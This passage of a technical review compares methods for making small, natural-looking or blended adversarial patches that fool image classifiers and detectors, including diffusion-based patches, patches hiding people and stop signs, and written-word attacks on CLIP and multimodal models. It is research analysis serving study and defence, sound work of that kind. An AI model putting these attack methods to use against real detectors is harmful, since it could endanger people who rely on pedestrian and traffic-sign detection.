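Most research on natural-looking patches since 2021 has kept the patch at a fixed size and tried to make it look better or attack more strongly. A stronger attack could still reduce the area needed, because an attacker can shrink the patch until it is only as effective as the old one. Other researchers have made smaller patches, but only by dropping a condition that the flower patches met, usually that the same patch works on almost any image.

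### Better picture generators

In the same year as the flower patches, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, used a similar method to hide people from object detectors. They used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, to generate a dog from a latent vector of 120 numbers, and pasted the dog onto people's clothes. They then used the gradient of the detector's confidence to adjust the latent vector. Their search ran much longer than the one for flowers, with up to 1,000 passes through 614 training photographs. It also covered a much wider range, since each latent number could vary between −50 and 50, although the generator was trained on numbers with a standard deviation of 1.

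Hu and colleagues count the detector's own results on unpatched images as correct, so average precision without a patch is 100%. On YOLOv2, their dog patch lowered it to 12%, the older noise-like AdvPatch to 2%, and a plain grey patch to 73%. They consider some trade-off between natural appearance and effectiveness inevitable, because detectors have learned from many photographs to ignore distortions that occur naturally. In a small test, ten people ranked five of their patches by how natural they looked, and the less natural a patch looked, the better it hid people from the detector.

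They also varied the size of the patch, which they express as a scale relative to the person. The middle column is based on two assumptions: that this scale is the side of the patch divided by the diagonal of the person's box, and that the box is three times as tall as it is wide.

| Patch scale | Share of the person's box | Average precision left (YOLOv4-tiny) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 1.6% |
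| 0.25 | 21% | 5.9% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 17.3% |
| 0.15 | 7.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 74.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.8% | 95.0% |

Reducing the patch's scale from 0.2 to 0.1, which quarters its area, removes most of the effect. The table doesn't show how much of this loss comes from the natural appearance, because Hu and colleagues didn't test a noise patch at the same sizes. They also don't say whether they searched for a new dog patch at each size or rescaled an existing one.

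Many of these patches cover a tiny share of the whole image. The people in the test photographs fill between 0.2% and 45% of the image, so a patch at scale 0.2 covers between about 0.03% and 6%. It reaches 2% only when the person fills at least 15%. But the patch only has to hide the person wearing it. To change a classifier's single answer for the whole scene, a patch that small would have to outweigh everything else in the picture.

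### Steering a diffusion model

Newer methods replace the generator with a diffusion model, which learns to make pictures by removing noise. During training, it sees pictures mixed with noise:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · n

Here x_0 is the clean picture and n is random noise. The number a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, so the picture gradually disappears. The network learns to predict n from x_t. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise it predicts. A text prompt such as "a dog" influences the predictions.

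An attacker can steer this process by changing the starting noise, a half-finished picture or the prompt. After each change, the model completes the picture, and the attacker pastes it onto photographs and uses the detector's gradient to decide what to change next. The denoising steps pull every candidate back towards pictures that fit the prompt, which helps the patch stay natural-looking.

In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) change a finished picture. In each round they add noise up to the halfway point, let the model remove it in three steps, and use the gradient to adjust the picture. Of the 114 people they surveyed, 69% judged their patch natural, compared with 14% for a patch by Hu and colleagues. Nearly everyone judged a real photograph natural.

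The better appearance barely weakened the attack. A dog patch made with the prompt active throughout reduced YOLOv4-tiny's average precision to 8.45%. Dropping the prompt after the first picture reduced it to 8.21%, but the patch no longer looked natural. Noise patches were still stronger. AdvPatch, a noise patch trained on a single detector, reduced average precision to a mean of 19.9% across nine detectors, while a natural-looking patch trained on all nine reduced it to 32.4%.

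*BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024) starts from a picture the attacker chooses. It runs the denoising backwards to find the half-noisy state from which the model would reproduce this picture, then changes each number in that state by at most 0.5. The paper reports that its patches rival noise patches. Its patch had a success rate of 79.1% on YOLOv4-tiny, compared with 69.0% for AdvPatch, but it was trained on that detector and AdvPatch was trained on another. On the ten detectors that neither patch was trained on, the two averaged 38.1% and 38.0%. T-SEA, a newer noise method designed to work on unfamiliar detectors, averaged 44.1% on the same ten.

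Even so, matching AdvPatch at the same size is progress. Wang and colleagues kept the scale at 0.2 throughout, so they didn't test smaller patches. They found that a second round of optimisation raised the attack's success on YOLOv4-tiny from 75.5% to 79.1%. It also lowered, from 77.6% to 69.4%, an automatic score for how well the patch still matched a description of the original picture.

### Does naturalness itself limit the search?

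Yan, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diff-NAT* that earlier methods lose attack strength because they fix too much in advance. Some fix a style, such as a cartoon, some fix one picture, and others fix the subject but let a generator vary the picture. Each choice limits the search to a small part of all natural-looking pictures.

Their own method also lets the subject of the picture change. It starts with the prompt "A high quality image of a dog" and treats the word "dog" as a list of adjustable numbers. The search alternates between changing these numbers and changing the starting noise, so the dog can change into another animal or object if that fools the detector better.

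Adjusting only the noise left YOLOv3 with an average precision of 56.5%, compared with 33.0% when only the word was adjusted and 22.9% when both were. The choice of subject therefore mattered more than the choice of picture within a subject. Results also varied greatly between fixed prompts. With only the noise adjustable and pictures generated at 512 by 512 pixels, a dog left 24.2%, an astronaut on a horse 25.4%, and a field of sunflowers 60.1%. Detecting people and classifying a scene are different tasks, but the comparison suggests that part of the loss of effectiveness in the flower experiments may come from requiring flowers rather than from requiring a natural look.

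The experiment supports the argument less clearly than it seems to, because raising the resolution had a similar effect. Generating the dog at 512 by 512 pixels instead of 256 by 256, without changing the subject, lowered average precision from 56.5% to 24.2%. That is nearly as low as the full method achieved at 256 by 256. The picture is later scaled to fit the person, so its pixel count does not affect the patch's area.

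The comparison with earlier methods is also uncertain. On YOLOv4-tiny, Yan and colleagues report 9.6% for their own patch, 23.7% for the patch by Hu and colleagues and 23.2% for the one by Lin and colleagues. The original papers report 8.7% for Hu's patch and 8.5% for Lin's. Yan and colleagues may have used a different version of the detector, which would put patches made for the old version at a disadvantage.

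Their result on YOLOv2 is more clearly an improvement, at 4.4% compared with 12.1% for Hu and colleagues. In the table of sizes above, moving from 12.1% to 4.4% takes about 1.4 times the area. If both patches were the same size relative to the person, the newer method could therefore make a patch about 30% smaller at the same strength. This is only a rough estimate, because the table comes from a different detector. A factor of 1.4 is also far less than the factor of five between 10% and 2%.

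### A 2% patch with a chosen position

Kazoom and colleagues use a network that alters a starting picture until it fools a classifier. They report high success with patches covering 2% of the image. The table gives their results for a ResNet on ImageNet, with areas calculated for images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Patch | Area | Any wrong answer | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 0.13% | 19.32% | 5.45% |
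| 16 × 16 | 0.51% | 80.21% | 67.54% |
| 32 × 32 | 2.04% | 97.75% | 93.79% |
| 64 × 64 | 8.16% | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| 128 × 128 | 32.65% | 100% | 100% |

The attack's success rate of 93.79% for the target class is about the same as that of the flower patches, which had at least five times the area. But the attack repositions the patch for every photograph. It computes a heat map of the regions that most support the target class in a separate ResNet-50, and puts the patch at the peak. When Kazoom and colleagues put a 32 by 32 patch at a random position instead, ResNet-50 classified only 2.2% of images as the target. Across all six networks, the rate ranged from 0.5% to 29.4%. With a patch covering 8.2% of the image, it still ranged only from 5.6% to 57.9%. A flower patch is larger, but its success rate stays above 90% when it is moved around the image.

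An attacker who needs to put the patch in a particular position has to know the photograph in advance. This is possible when the attacker uploads the image, but not when somebody else will photograph a sticker from an unknown angle. But an attacker who uploads the image can usually change every pixel slightly, and so has less to gain from a patch.

The figures also need checking. An unpatched ResNet-50 misclassified about 25% of the images, yet the smallest patch supposedly caused errors on only 19.32% of all images. Kazoom and colleagues may have left out images the network already misclassified, but their formula includes them. They also define the target-class rate as the share of patched images that the model assigns to the target in the appendix, but as the share of patches that a classifier assigns to the target when shown alone in the main text. If the second definition applies, most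 of these patches resemble the target, at least to a classifier.

Other numbers look like copying errors. Two transformers have identical results for random placement, to two decimal places. The 64 by 64 row in the table above matches the main results for ViT-B/16, a transformer, not those for ResNet-50. Until someone repeats the experiment, the 2% result is best taken as a sign that a well-placed patch can be small.

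### Changing the generator from the inside

A month before the flower patches appeared, *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) described a universal, targeted attack with natural-looking patches that cover one sixteenth (6.25%) of the image. The researchers wanted to learn which visible features cause a network to misclassify images. They placed the patch at random positions, which makes the attack harder than keeping it in one corner.

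The method changes the values inside one of BigGAN's layers while the image is being generated. This puts it between the two attacks of Doan and colleagues, one of which adjusts only the latent vector while the other retrains the whole generator. It also adds three penalties to keep the patch natural-looking. They apply when a discriminator classifies the patch as fake, when a classifier can't clearly assign it to one kind of object, and when it looks like the target.

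Casper and colleagues made 250 patches with this method and 250 with each of six variants, for randomly chosen targets on a ResNet-50. The model's confidence in the target varied widely, largely because some targets are much easier than others. Patches made by adjusting pixels directly, as Brown and colleagues did, were the weakest of the seven kinds at the same size. The search for these noise patches probably missed better ones, as in other cases where natural-looking patches do better. The comparison also kept only patches that the network did not recognize as the target on their own, which may have favored the generator, since it may have excluded some of the strongest noise patches.

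This is the best evidence so far that a universal patch can be smaller than 10% without being plain noise. It doesn't settle how natural a 6.25% patch can look, because Casper and colleagues used networks rather than people to assess appearance. They call the results imperfect in this respect and didn't intend to fool human viewers.

### Real photographs

The surest way to get a natural picture is to use an existing photograph. In a copy-and-paste attack, the attacker pastes an unaltered part of one photograph into another. In an example from Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, pasting a traffic light into a picture of a bee changed the model's label from "bee" (55% confidence) to "fly" (97% confidence).

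Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search for such pictures:

1. They make ten adversarial patches with the generator method for one pair of classes, such as "envelope" (the original class) and "carton" (the target).
2. They compare these with 265,457 ordinary pictures, using the features that the target network computes just before its answer.
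3. They keep the 300 most similar pictures, leaving out any for which the network ranks the target among its top ten classes.
4. They paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the original class and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target most.

The patches presumably covered about 6.25% of the image, the default in the earlier paper. The success rate is the share of patched images that the model assigns to the target, minus the share it assigns to the target without the patch.

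For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the researchers attacked the five classes that the network most often confuses with it. Of the 50,000 pictures they found, 3,451 (6.9%) worked on at least half of the photographs. Only 10.4% of the controls, which were crops from the centre of real pictures of the target, did the same, so showing the target rarely works at this size either.

Attacks between unrelated classes were much harder. In 100 attacks meant to make the network see a vehicle, street sign or traffic light in place of an item of clothing, only one of the 1,000 chosen pictures succeeded on at least half of the photographs, while the generator's patches usually did. The chosen pictures also had to work only on photographs of one class, whereas a flower patch has to work on photographs of every class.

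By contrast, flower patches reached about 94% on ImageNet as a whole. A generator can produce far more pictures than any collection contains, and the search can follow the gradient to the effective ones. But the generated pictures may also contain faint artefacts, absent from real photographs, that help fool the network.

### Written words

Models that have learned to read can be fooled without any search. CLIP is the best-known example. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), Goh and colleagues found in 2021 that a handwritten label on an object makes CLIP name whatever is written there, regardless of what the object looks like. The attacker chooses the wrong answer by writing it, and can put the same label on many objects. The label works like a backdoor trigger, except that CLIP learns to respond to it through ordinary training on captioned pictures.

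Some attention heads in CLIP's later layers carry information from the written word to the class token. The defence in *Dyslexify* (2025) finds these heads and suppresses them without retraining the model.

The attack works on many models, but not reliably. *Not What You Asked For* reports that SCAM, a collection of real photographs with misleading labels, lowered the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26%. The wording also matters. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) compared 579 attack texts, separating cases in which the model answers with the written word from cases in which it gives another wrong answer.

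Text has to be large enough for the model to read. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude, on attack texts drawn as pictures. With a 6-pixel font, the attacks succeeded between 0.3% and 24% of the time, depending on the model. One reading model's internal representation of the picture also moved closer to its representation of the text as the font grew from 6 to 26 pixels.

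On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the word "toaster" in 12-pixel type takes up a strip of about 45 by 14 pixels, or 1.3% of the image. A readable label can therefore cover less than 2%, but these experiments don't show how often a label that small would succeed. The method also depends on how the model was trained. The classifiers behind the 10% and 2% figures were trained on photographs with class labels, not captions, so they are much less likely to associate a written word with the thing it names.

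A label is natural in that people see writing everywhere, but anyone who can read will notice that "toaster" is an odd label for an apple. SceneTAP, another method described in *Not What You Asked For*, tries to avoid this by having a language model choose words and positions that suit the scene.

### How the methods compare

None of these methods produces a universal, targeted, natural-looking patch that fools an ordinary image classifier while covering 2% of the image or less. The generator-made patches in *Hidden in Plain Sight* reached 77% success at 2% coverage, but they attacked a robot's actions rather than a classifier's output.

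In the table, "AP" is average precision, which is 100% without a patch, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Method | Patch area | Success | Same patch for any image? | Kind of naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doan and colleagues, flowers | 10% to 20% of the image | 94.1% to 95.1%, chosen class | Yes | Generated flower, judged by viewers |
| Hu and colleagues | About 13% of the person's box | AP 17.3% on YOLOv4-tiny | Yes | Generated dog, judged by viewers |
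| Lin and colleagues | Fixed, not varied | AP 8.5% on YOLOv4-tiny | Yes | Generated from a prompt, judged by viewers |
| Wang and colleagues | About 13% of the person's box | 79.1% on YOLOv4-tiny | Yes | Stays close to a chosen picture |
| Yan and colleagues | Fixed share of the person's box | AP 4.4% on YOLOv2 | Yes | Generated, with a subject that can change |
| Kazoom and colleagues | 2.04% of the image | 93.8%, chosen class | No, new position for each image | Stays close to a starting picture |
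| Casper and colleagues (2021) | 6.25% of the image | Varies widely with the target | Yes | Generated object, judged by networks |
| Casper and colleagues (2022), similar classes | Presumably 6.25% of the image | 6.9% of pictures work at least half the time | Only within one class | Real photograph |
| Casper and colleagues (2022), unrelated classes | Presumably 6.25% of the image | 0.1% of pictures work at least half the time | Only within one class | Real photograph |
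| Misleading labels (SCAM) | Depends on the word and font | Accuracy falls by 26% on average | Yes, if the model can read | Ordinary writing |

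## Patches blended into the image, where more area hides better

The patches described so far add something new to the scene, such as a flower, a dog or a written word, and larger patches are easier to see. A blended patch starts as an exact copy of the part of the image it covers, and the attacker then changes its pixels as little as possible. A larger blended patch can be harder to see, because an attacker with more pixels can change each of them less. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang developed such an attack and measured how its visibility depends on area.

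### How the attack hides its changes

Dutta and Zhang first look for a place where the model is vulnerable and people are unlikely to notice a change. They compute two maps of the photograph. The first, J, comes from Grad-CAM, a standard method for finding the regions that support a classifier's answer. The second estimates how easily people would notice a change at each pixel:

Sens = 1 / (σ + λ)

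Here σ measures how much the pixel values vary around that point, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A change is harder to see in grass than in a clear sky, so Sens is low where the image has a lot of texture. Dutta and Zhang measure the variation horizontally and vertically and use the smaller of the two. A vertical edge varies a lot from left to right but hardly at all from top to bottom, so it counts as sensitive. They put the patch where the sum of J / Sens over its pixels is highest.

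The attack then changes the patch to raise the target's probability, lower that of the correct class, and keep down a measure of visibility:

D = average over the patch of Sens · |x' − x|

Each step multiplies a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor. The pixel becomes brighter or darker but keeps its base colour, and people notice this less than a change of colour. A completely black pixel can't change, and the attacker can adjust only one value per pixel instead of three. The search stops when the model's confidence in the target reaches 90%, or after 1,000 steps.

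In their main test, Dutta and Zhang added patches of 84 by 84 pixels, or 14% of the image, to 1,000 ImageNet photographs to get them classified as "toaster". The table gives the results for Swin Transformer Base, a vision transformer. Both similarity scores compare the patch with the pixels it replaced. GDPA uses a generator to make patches that are partly see-through. MPGD is an ordinary gradient attack that can change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

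| Patch covering 14% | Targeted success | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 97.9% | 0.003 | 0.77 |
| Karmon and colleagues | 100% | 0.004 | 0.78 |
| GDPA | 85.1% | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| MPGD | 70.5% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| IAP | 99.4% | 0.97 | 0.07 |

In the survey, 28 people with a background in machine learning noticed only 4.2% of the IAP patches but 94.5% of the MPGD patches. Their SSIM scores differ much less, so nearly everyone can still notice a patch that scores 0.80.

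Most of the concealment comes from the rule for changing pixels. When Dutta and Zhang replaced it with Adam, a standard optimisation method, success rose to 100% but SSIM fell to 0.13. The penalty on D made almost no difference. According to the *IAP* supplement, raising its weight from 0 to 13 kept SSIM between 0.943 and 0.946 and success between 98.8% and 99.1%.

### Larger patches are fainter

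Dutta and Zhang repeated the attack on the same network with patches of seven sizes:

| Patch area | Targeted success | SSIM inside the patch | LPIPS inside the patch | SSIM of the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.2% | 0.640 | 0.413 | 0.992 |
| 4% | 90.7% | 0.784 | 0.308 | 0.991 |
| 6% | 94.2% | 0.854 | 0.024 | 0.991 |
| 8% | 97.3% | 0.896 | 0.183 | 0.991 |
| 10% | 98.1% | 0.920 | 0.152 | 0.992 |
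| 12% | 99.0% | 0.934 | 0.126 | 0.992 |
| 14% | 99.4% | 0.970 | 0.070 | 0.994 |

A larger patch is better for this attacker because success and similarity inside the patch both rise with area. The LPIPS of 0.024 at 6% is probably a misprint for 0.24, which would fit the values above and below it. The improvement from 12% to 14% is also suspiciously large. The tests of the penalty's weight, presumably also at 14%, gave an SSIM of about 0.94, which fits the trend better than 0.970.

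The whole-image score barely changes, because a small, heavily altered patch and a large, lightly altered one affect the average about equally. The claim that larger patches are harder to see therefore depends on the scores inside the patch. Dutta and Zhang don't report D itself at each size, or a survey that varied the size.

The 72.2% success rate at 2% also depends on how long the search runs. At 6%, raising the maximum from 1,000 to 3,500 steps increased success from 94.2% to 98.6%, while SSIM fell from 0.854 to 0.834. A longer search might also increase success at 2% but make the patch more visible.

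### Why spreading the change works

The linear toy model used earlier also explains why area helps here. To shift the total by S, an attacker who spreads the work evenly over k pixels has to change each of them by

c = S / k

Suppose each pixel in a 32 by 32 patch, about 2% of the image, has to change by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change that large, 89 of 255 brightness steps, would be obvious. In an 84 by 84 patch, each pixel has to change by only 0.05, or 13 steps.

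The total change, k · c, is S in both cases. Spreading it over more pixels helps the attacker because people overlook changes that are small enough. If people noticed a patch according to its total change, spreading would not help. D falls as the patch grows in either case, because it divides the same total by more pixels.

The measured changes shrink more slowly than 1/k. The *IAP* supplement also gives the squared error inside the patch relative to the image's brightness, in decibels. This score improves from 21.07 at 2% to 28.90 at 12%, so the typical change per pixel became about 2.5 times smaller, while the toy model predicts six times smaller. One likely reason is that the attack puts a small patch in the best available place, and a larger one has to include pixels that affect the model's output less. The search also stops as soon as the model's confidence is high enough, rather than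 continuing to look for the faintest patch that works.

A blended patch that covers the whole photograph is the older kind of attack, which changes every pixel slightly. A smaller blended patch falls between that attack and an ordinary adversarial patch, and it shares some of the older attack's weaknesses.

### One photograph at a time

Dutta and Zhang make a new patch for every photograph, with full access to the model. This takes about 19 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor. They also tried a black-box version, which prepares the patch on a different network and then refines it with up to 12,000 queries to the target. This version caused errors on 89% to 97% of photographs, depending on the network, with patches covering 14% of the image. Any wrong answer counted as a success.

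Dutta and Zhang also ran a physical test, in which printed patches fooled the model about 70% of the time. These patches started from a picture of a sticker instead of the scene's own pixels, so they were disguised rather than blended. The test used five photographs of each of five objects and counted any wrong answer as a success, and they give no result for an ordinary sticker. There is still no test of a printed patch that blends into its background. Such a patch would have to match whatever it covers in every light and from every angle, which is hard unless the surface is flat and the camera stays still.

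### What printing does to faint changes

Even a patch that matched its background perfectly would still have to work after being printed and photographed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested this with faint changes to whole photographs. They printed the altered images, photographed the prints with a phone, and counted how many attacks no longer worked because Inception v3 gave the correct answer again. The table compares single-step attacks with attacks that approach the least likely class in many small steps.

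| Largest change, in brightness steps | Single-step attacks undone | Many-step attacks undone |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 82.1% |

Fainter changes were generally lost more often, but many of the cruder single-step attacks survived. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference to the subtler patterns found by many-step attacks, which depend on exact pixel values. Further tests on digital images support this. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 20% of attacks of any kind, while blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the many-step ones. Printing and photographing an image also blurs it and adds noise.

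IAP is one of the many-step attacks, taking 379 steps on average. It targets one class and makes its largest changes in fine texture. Dutta and Zhang concede that single pixels can be unnaturally brighter or darker than their neighbours, and a slight blur would remove much of that detail.

Faint changes can survive printing and photographing if the attacker includes the real printer and camera in the search. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) print and photograph the image after every step of the search and run the model on the photograph. They can't compute a gradient through a printer, so they assume that brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph. They tested six images, five of which the model classified correctly when printed without an attack. With changes of at most 4 brightness levels, the model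 still classified three printed images correctly after an ordinary many-step attack, and none after theirs.

Six images are very few, and the attack requires a new print and photograph at every step. Xu and colleagues tested faint patches only in a driving simulator, by slightly altering a painting displayed in the street. Changes of at most 8 brightness steps lowered a detector's average precision from 43.29% to 4.22%. The painting is a large, visible object, so this patch was also disguised rather than blended into the street.

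### Translucent patches

A translucent patch lets the scene show through, so it can be fainter than an opaque one without matching the background. The masking formula stays the same, except that the mask m can take any value between 0 and 1. Each pixel then changes by m · (p − x), so halving the opacity halves the change.

In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020), Fendley, Lennon and colleagues optimised a patch's pattern and opacity together. They tested universal, targeted patches at random positions on ResNet-50. They measured how obtrusive a patch is by its average opacity, so a large, faint patch can count the same as a small, solid one. In the toy model, two such patches would be equally effective. In the experiment, the large translucent patches did at least as well as the small opaque ones. Part of the advantage may come from training, since the translucent patches were trained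 for 1,200 rounds and the opaque ones for 500, although Fendley and colleagues considered both sufficient.

The translucent patches were 40% to 50% as wide as the image, so they covered 16% to 25% of its area if they were square. Fendley and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how average opacity relates to what people perceive. A faint toaster pattern over a quarter of a photograph may be more noticeable than a small solid sticker.

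Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put the translucent patch on the camera lens, where it affects every picture. Their patch was a transparent sticker printed with small dots. The lens can't focus on anything so close, so each dot appears as a blurry, see-through spot, and the attacker can't use fine detail. Each sticker was meant to make the classifier mistake one class for another, such as "keyboard" for "mouse", and this worked about half the time.

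Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, used the same approach to hide stop signs from YOLOv5. Eight translucent shapes lowered the average precision for stop signs from 95.17% to 93.85% at a maximum opacity of 0.1, to 51.75% at 0.5 and to 36.55% at 0.9. At a maximum opacity of 0.4, average precision fell from 91.15% with three shapes to 53.11% with ten. An attacker can therefore trade opacity for area here too, within limits. When Zolfi and colleagues put a printed patch on a real lens and filmed driving videos on a screen, the detector missed 42.27% of the stop signs, compared with 20.57% for a patch with random shapes. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) also treats transparency as a setting the attacker can adjust.

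### What a 2% blended patch leaves open

IAP reaches 72.2% targeted success with a patch covering 2% of the image, but it doesn't produce the smaller flower that Doan and colleagues left to future research. A blended patch doesn't depict an object of its own, and it looks like a misplaced piece of the original photograph when placed on any other.

The blended patch is also least well hidden at 2% of the sizes tested. Its SSIM of 0.640 and LPIPS of 0.413 are worse than those of the 14% MPGD patches, a kind that viewers nearly always spotted. People might still overlook it because it is so small, but no survey has tested this. An attacker who only wants to avoid notice, and who can edit the image file, would do better with a larger blended patch. Shrinking a flower patch is a different problem, because the same few pixels have to show a convincing flower and fool the model on photographs the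 attacker has never seen.

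## What a smaller natural patch would change: viewing distance and defences

How much of the image a printed patch covers depends on the camera's distance. If the camera moves twice as far away, the patch looks half as wide and half as high, so with d in metres

share at distance d = share at 1 metre / d²

A flower that covers 10% of the image at one metre covers 2.5% at two metres and 1.1% at three. If it works only when it covers at least 10%, the camera has to be within one metre. If it worked from 2% upwards, the same print would work up to √(10/2) ≈ 2.24 metres away, and the area of floor from which it works would be five times as large.

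A camera with a square image and a 60-degree field of view takes in a scene 5.8 metres wide at five metres. At that distance, a square print has to be 1.8 metres wide to cover 10% of the image and 82 centimetres wide to cover 2%. An A4 sheet has to be within about 70 centimetres of the same camera to cover 10% of the image and within about 1.5 metres to cover 2%.

The calculation assumes that the model receives the whole image, but many face and traffic-sign classifiers receive only the face or sign, cropped and enlarged. For these classifiers, a sticker on a sign covers the same share of the input at any distance, and only loses detail as the camera moves away. The calculation also assumes that a patch that works when it covers 2% of the image still works when the camera moves closer and the patch covers more.

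### Tests with printed patches

In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested natural-looking patches at several sizes and distances. They used the method of Hu and colleagues to make pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear that lower a detector's confidence in a stop sign. They printed each picture in three sizes and stuck it to a sign at three places in turn. A small research car, parked between 0.30 and 0.90 metres away, ran the detector on its camera images for 15 seconds per test. White and black squares of the same sizes served as controls.

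The table gives the average change in the detector's confidence. In each cell, the first figure is for the three natural-looking patches and the figure in brackets is for the two plain squares. Without a patch, confidence was between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the distance.

| Distance | Small patch | Medium patch | Large patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | −0.18 (+0.01) | −0.30 (−0.20) | −0.35 (−0.25) |
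| 0.38 m | −0.01 (+0.01) | −0.16 (−0.07) | −0.30 (−0.25) |
| 0.45 m | 0.00 (−0.01) | −0.03 (−0.03) | −0.11 (−0.11) |
| 0.60 m | +0.02 (0.00) | 0.00 (−0.05) | −0.08 (−0.10) |
| 0.90 m | −0.01 (−0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02) | −0.01 (−0.05) |

At 0.30 metres, the three patch sizes covered 6.3%, 10.7% and 14.2% of the image. The large patches lowered confidence most, but plain squares of the same size produced most of that drop just by hiding part of the sign. The picture on the patch mattered most at the small size, where plain squares had no effect.

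The inverse-square rule gives the patch's approximate share of the image at the other distances. At 0.38 metres, the small patch covered about 3.9% of the image and its effect had almost disappeared. The patch covered less than 6% of the image in nine of the fifteen combinations of size and distance, and in those nine the natural-looking patches never beat the plain squares by more than about 0.02. These patches therefore seem to need at least 6% of the image, even though they only had to affect one object.

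The share of the image a patch covers doesn't exactly predict its effect. The small patch at 0.30 metres, the medium one at 0.38 and the large one at 0.45 covered between 6.3% and 6.7% of the image, but they lowered confidence by 0.18, 0.16 and 0.11. D'Urso and colleagues made the patches on a larger version of the detector than the one in the car, which may have weakened them. They report only confidence, not how often the car missed the sign. Even the most effective patch left an average confidence of 0.42.

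In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut (2023) printed the same noise-like patch on two shirts, at 35 by 25 and 25 by 19 centimetres, and filmed one person wearing each shirt from two metres away. The detector YOLOv2 missed the person in 43% of the frames with the large print and 22% with the small one. A checkerboard shirt never hid the person. The small print has 54% of the area of the large one, so it looked as big as the large one would from 2.7 metres. By this comparison, moving the camera back 70 centimetres would halve the patch's success rate. These figures are rough because each comes from about 200 frames of one six-second video.

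Niederhut trained a second patch for small sizes. It succeeded in 2% of frames when printed small and in none when printed large. He suggests that very small patches are hard to improve by search. But he trained only one patch at each size, so bad luck in the search could also explain the result.

Fendley and colleagues studied the same question on a much larger scale before they developed their translucent patches. They made universal patches for 100 target classes on ResNet-50, trained each over a limited range of sizes, and tested them over the full range. Patches trained at large sizes worked better at small sizes than patches trained at small sizes did at large ones. Fendley and colleagues think this is probably because a search over many pixels relies less on any single pixel, so more of the pattern survives shrinking. Success fell sharply once a patch was narrower than 30% of the image's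 width, which is 9% of the image's area if the patch is square.

Both experiments suggest that training a flower only at 2% of the image might not be enough to gain the extra distance. As a camera moves from 2.24 metres away to one metre, the flower grows from 2% of the image to 10%, and a patch made for the smaller size may stop working on the way. The attacker would have to train it over the whole range of sizes, which makes the search harder.

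### Why distance costs more than area

A distant patch also loses detail, because several of its pixels merge into one and their colours average out, blurring fine patterns. Niederhut separated this effect from the loss of area with a shirt covered in a repeating pattern, which hid its wearer in 89% of frames. He shrank the images before giving them to the detector, so the pattern had fewer pixels but covered the same share of the image. At half the width and height, the pattern still hid the wearer in 79% of frames, but at a quarter it did so in only 7%. If shrinking had simply made people harder to detect, these percentages would have risen.

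*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, from November 2025, describes patches designed to survive such averaging. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues build each patch from regions of uniform colour called superpixels, and the search adjusts both their colours and their boundaries. A large area of one colour keeps that colour when the image shrinks. On digital images, the two best patches lowered YOLOv2's average precision from 100% to 16.3% and 22.2%, compared with 25.0% for the noise-like AdvPatch. Dividing a finished patch into superpixels lowered it only to 30.6%, so the search has to account for them from the start.

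Against a person detector, patches with fewer than about 1,000 superpixels had little effect, and using more brought no further gain. A 32 by 32 patch, about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, has only 1,024 pixels. If a classifier patch needed as many superpixels, nearly every pixel would have to be its own superpixel, and averaging the colours within each one would change almost nothing. The threshold may be different for a classifier, however.

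In the physical test, a screen showing the patch stood in front of life-size cardboard figures, and the camera moved from two to nine metres away. The superpixel patches worked better than AdvPatch at most distances. All the patches tended to lose their effect as the distance grew, but the results were erratic, with large jumps between neighbouring distances. In tests on real people, the patches failed in most of the positions and rotations tried. The superpixel patches look like coloured mosaics, so the experiment doesn't show whether a natural-looking picture could use the same coarse structure. The large areas of similar colour in flowers may help.

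In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found that distance weakens printed patches. They photographed 30 kinds of patch from three, six and nine metres. The detectors' average precision for people rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres.

### How a proof against patches works

A patch that works at a small size helps an attacker when the camera is far away, but a larger patch has an advantage against some defences. A certified defence, for example, comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer on a given image. The proof covers any pattern that fits within that size, whether it looks like noise or a flower.

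Most of these proofs use masks that blank out part of the image. If a mask hides the whole patch, the model receives the same input as it would from the clean image with that mask. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the defence uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is.

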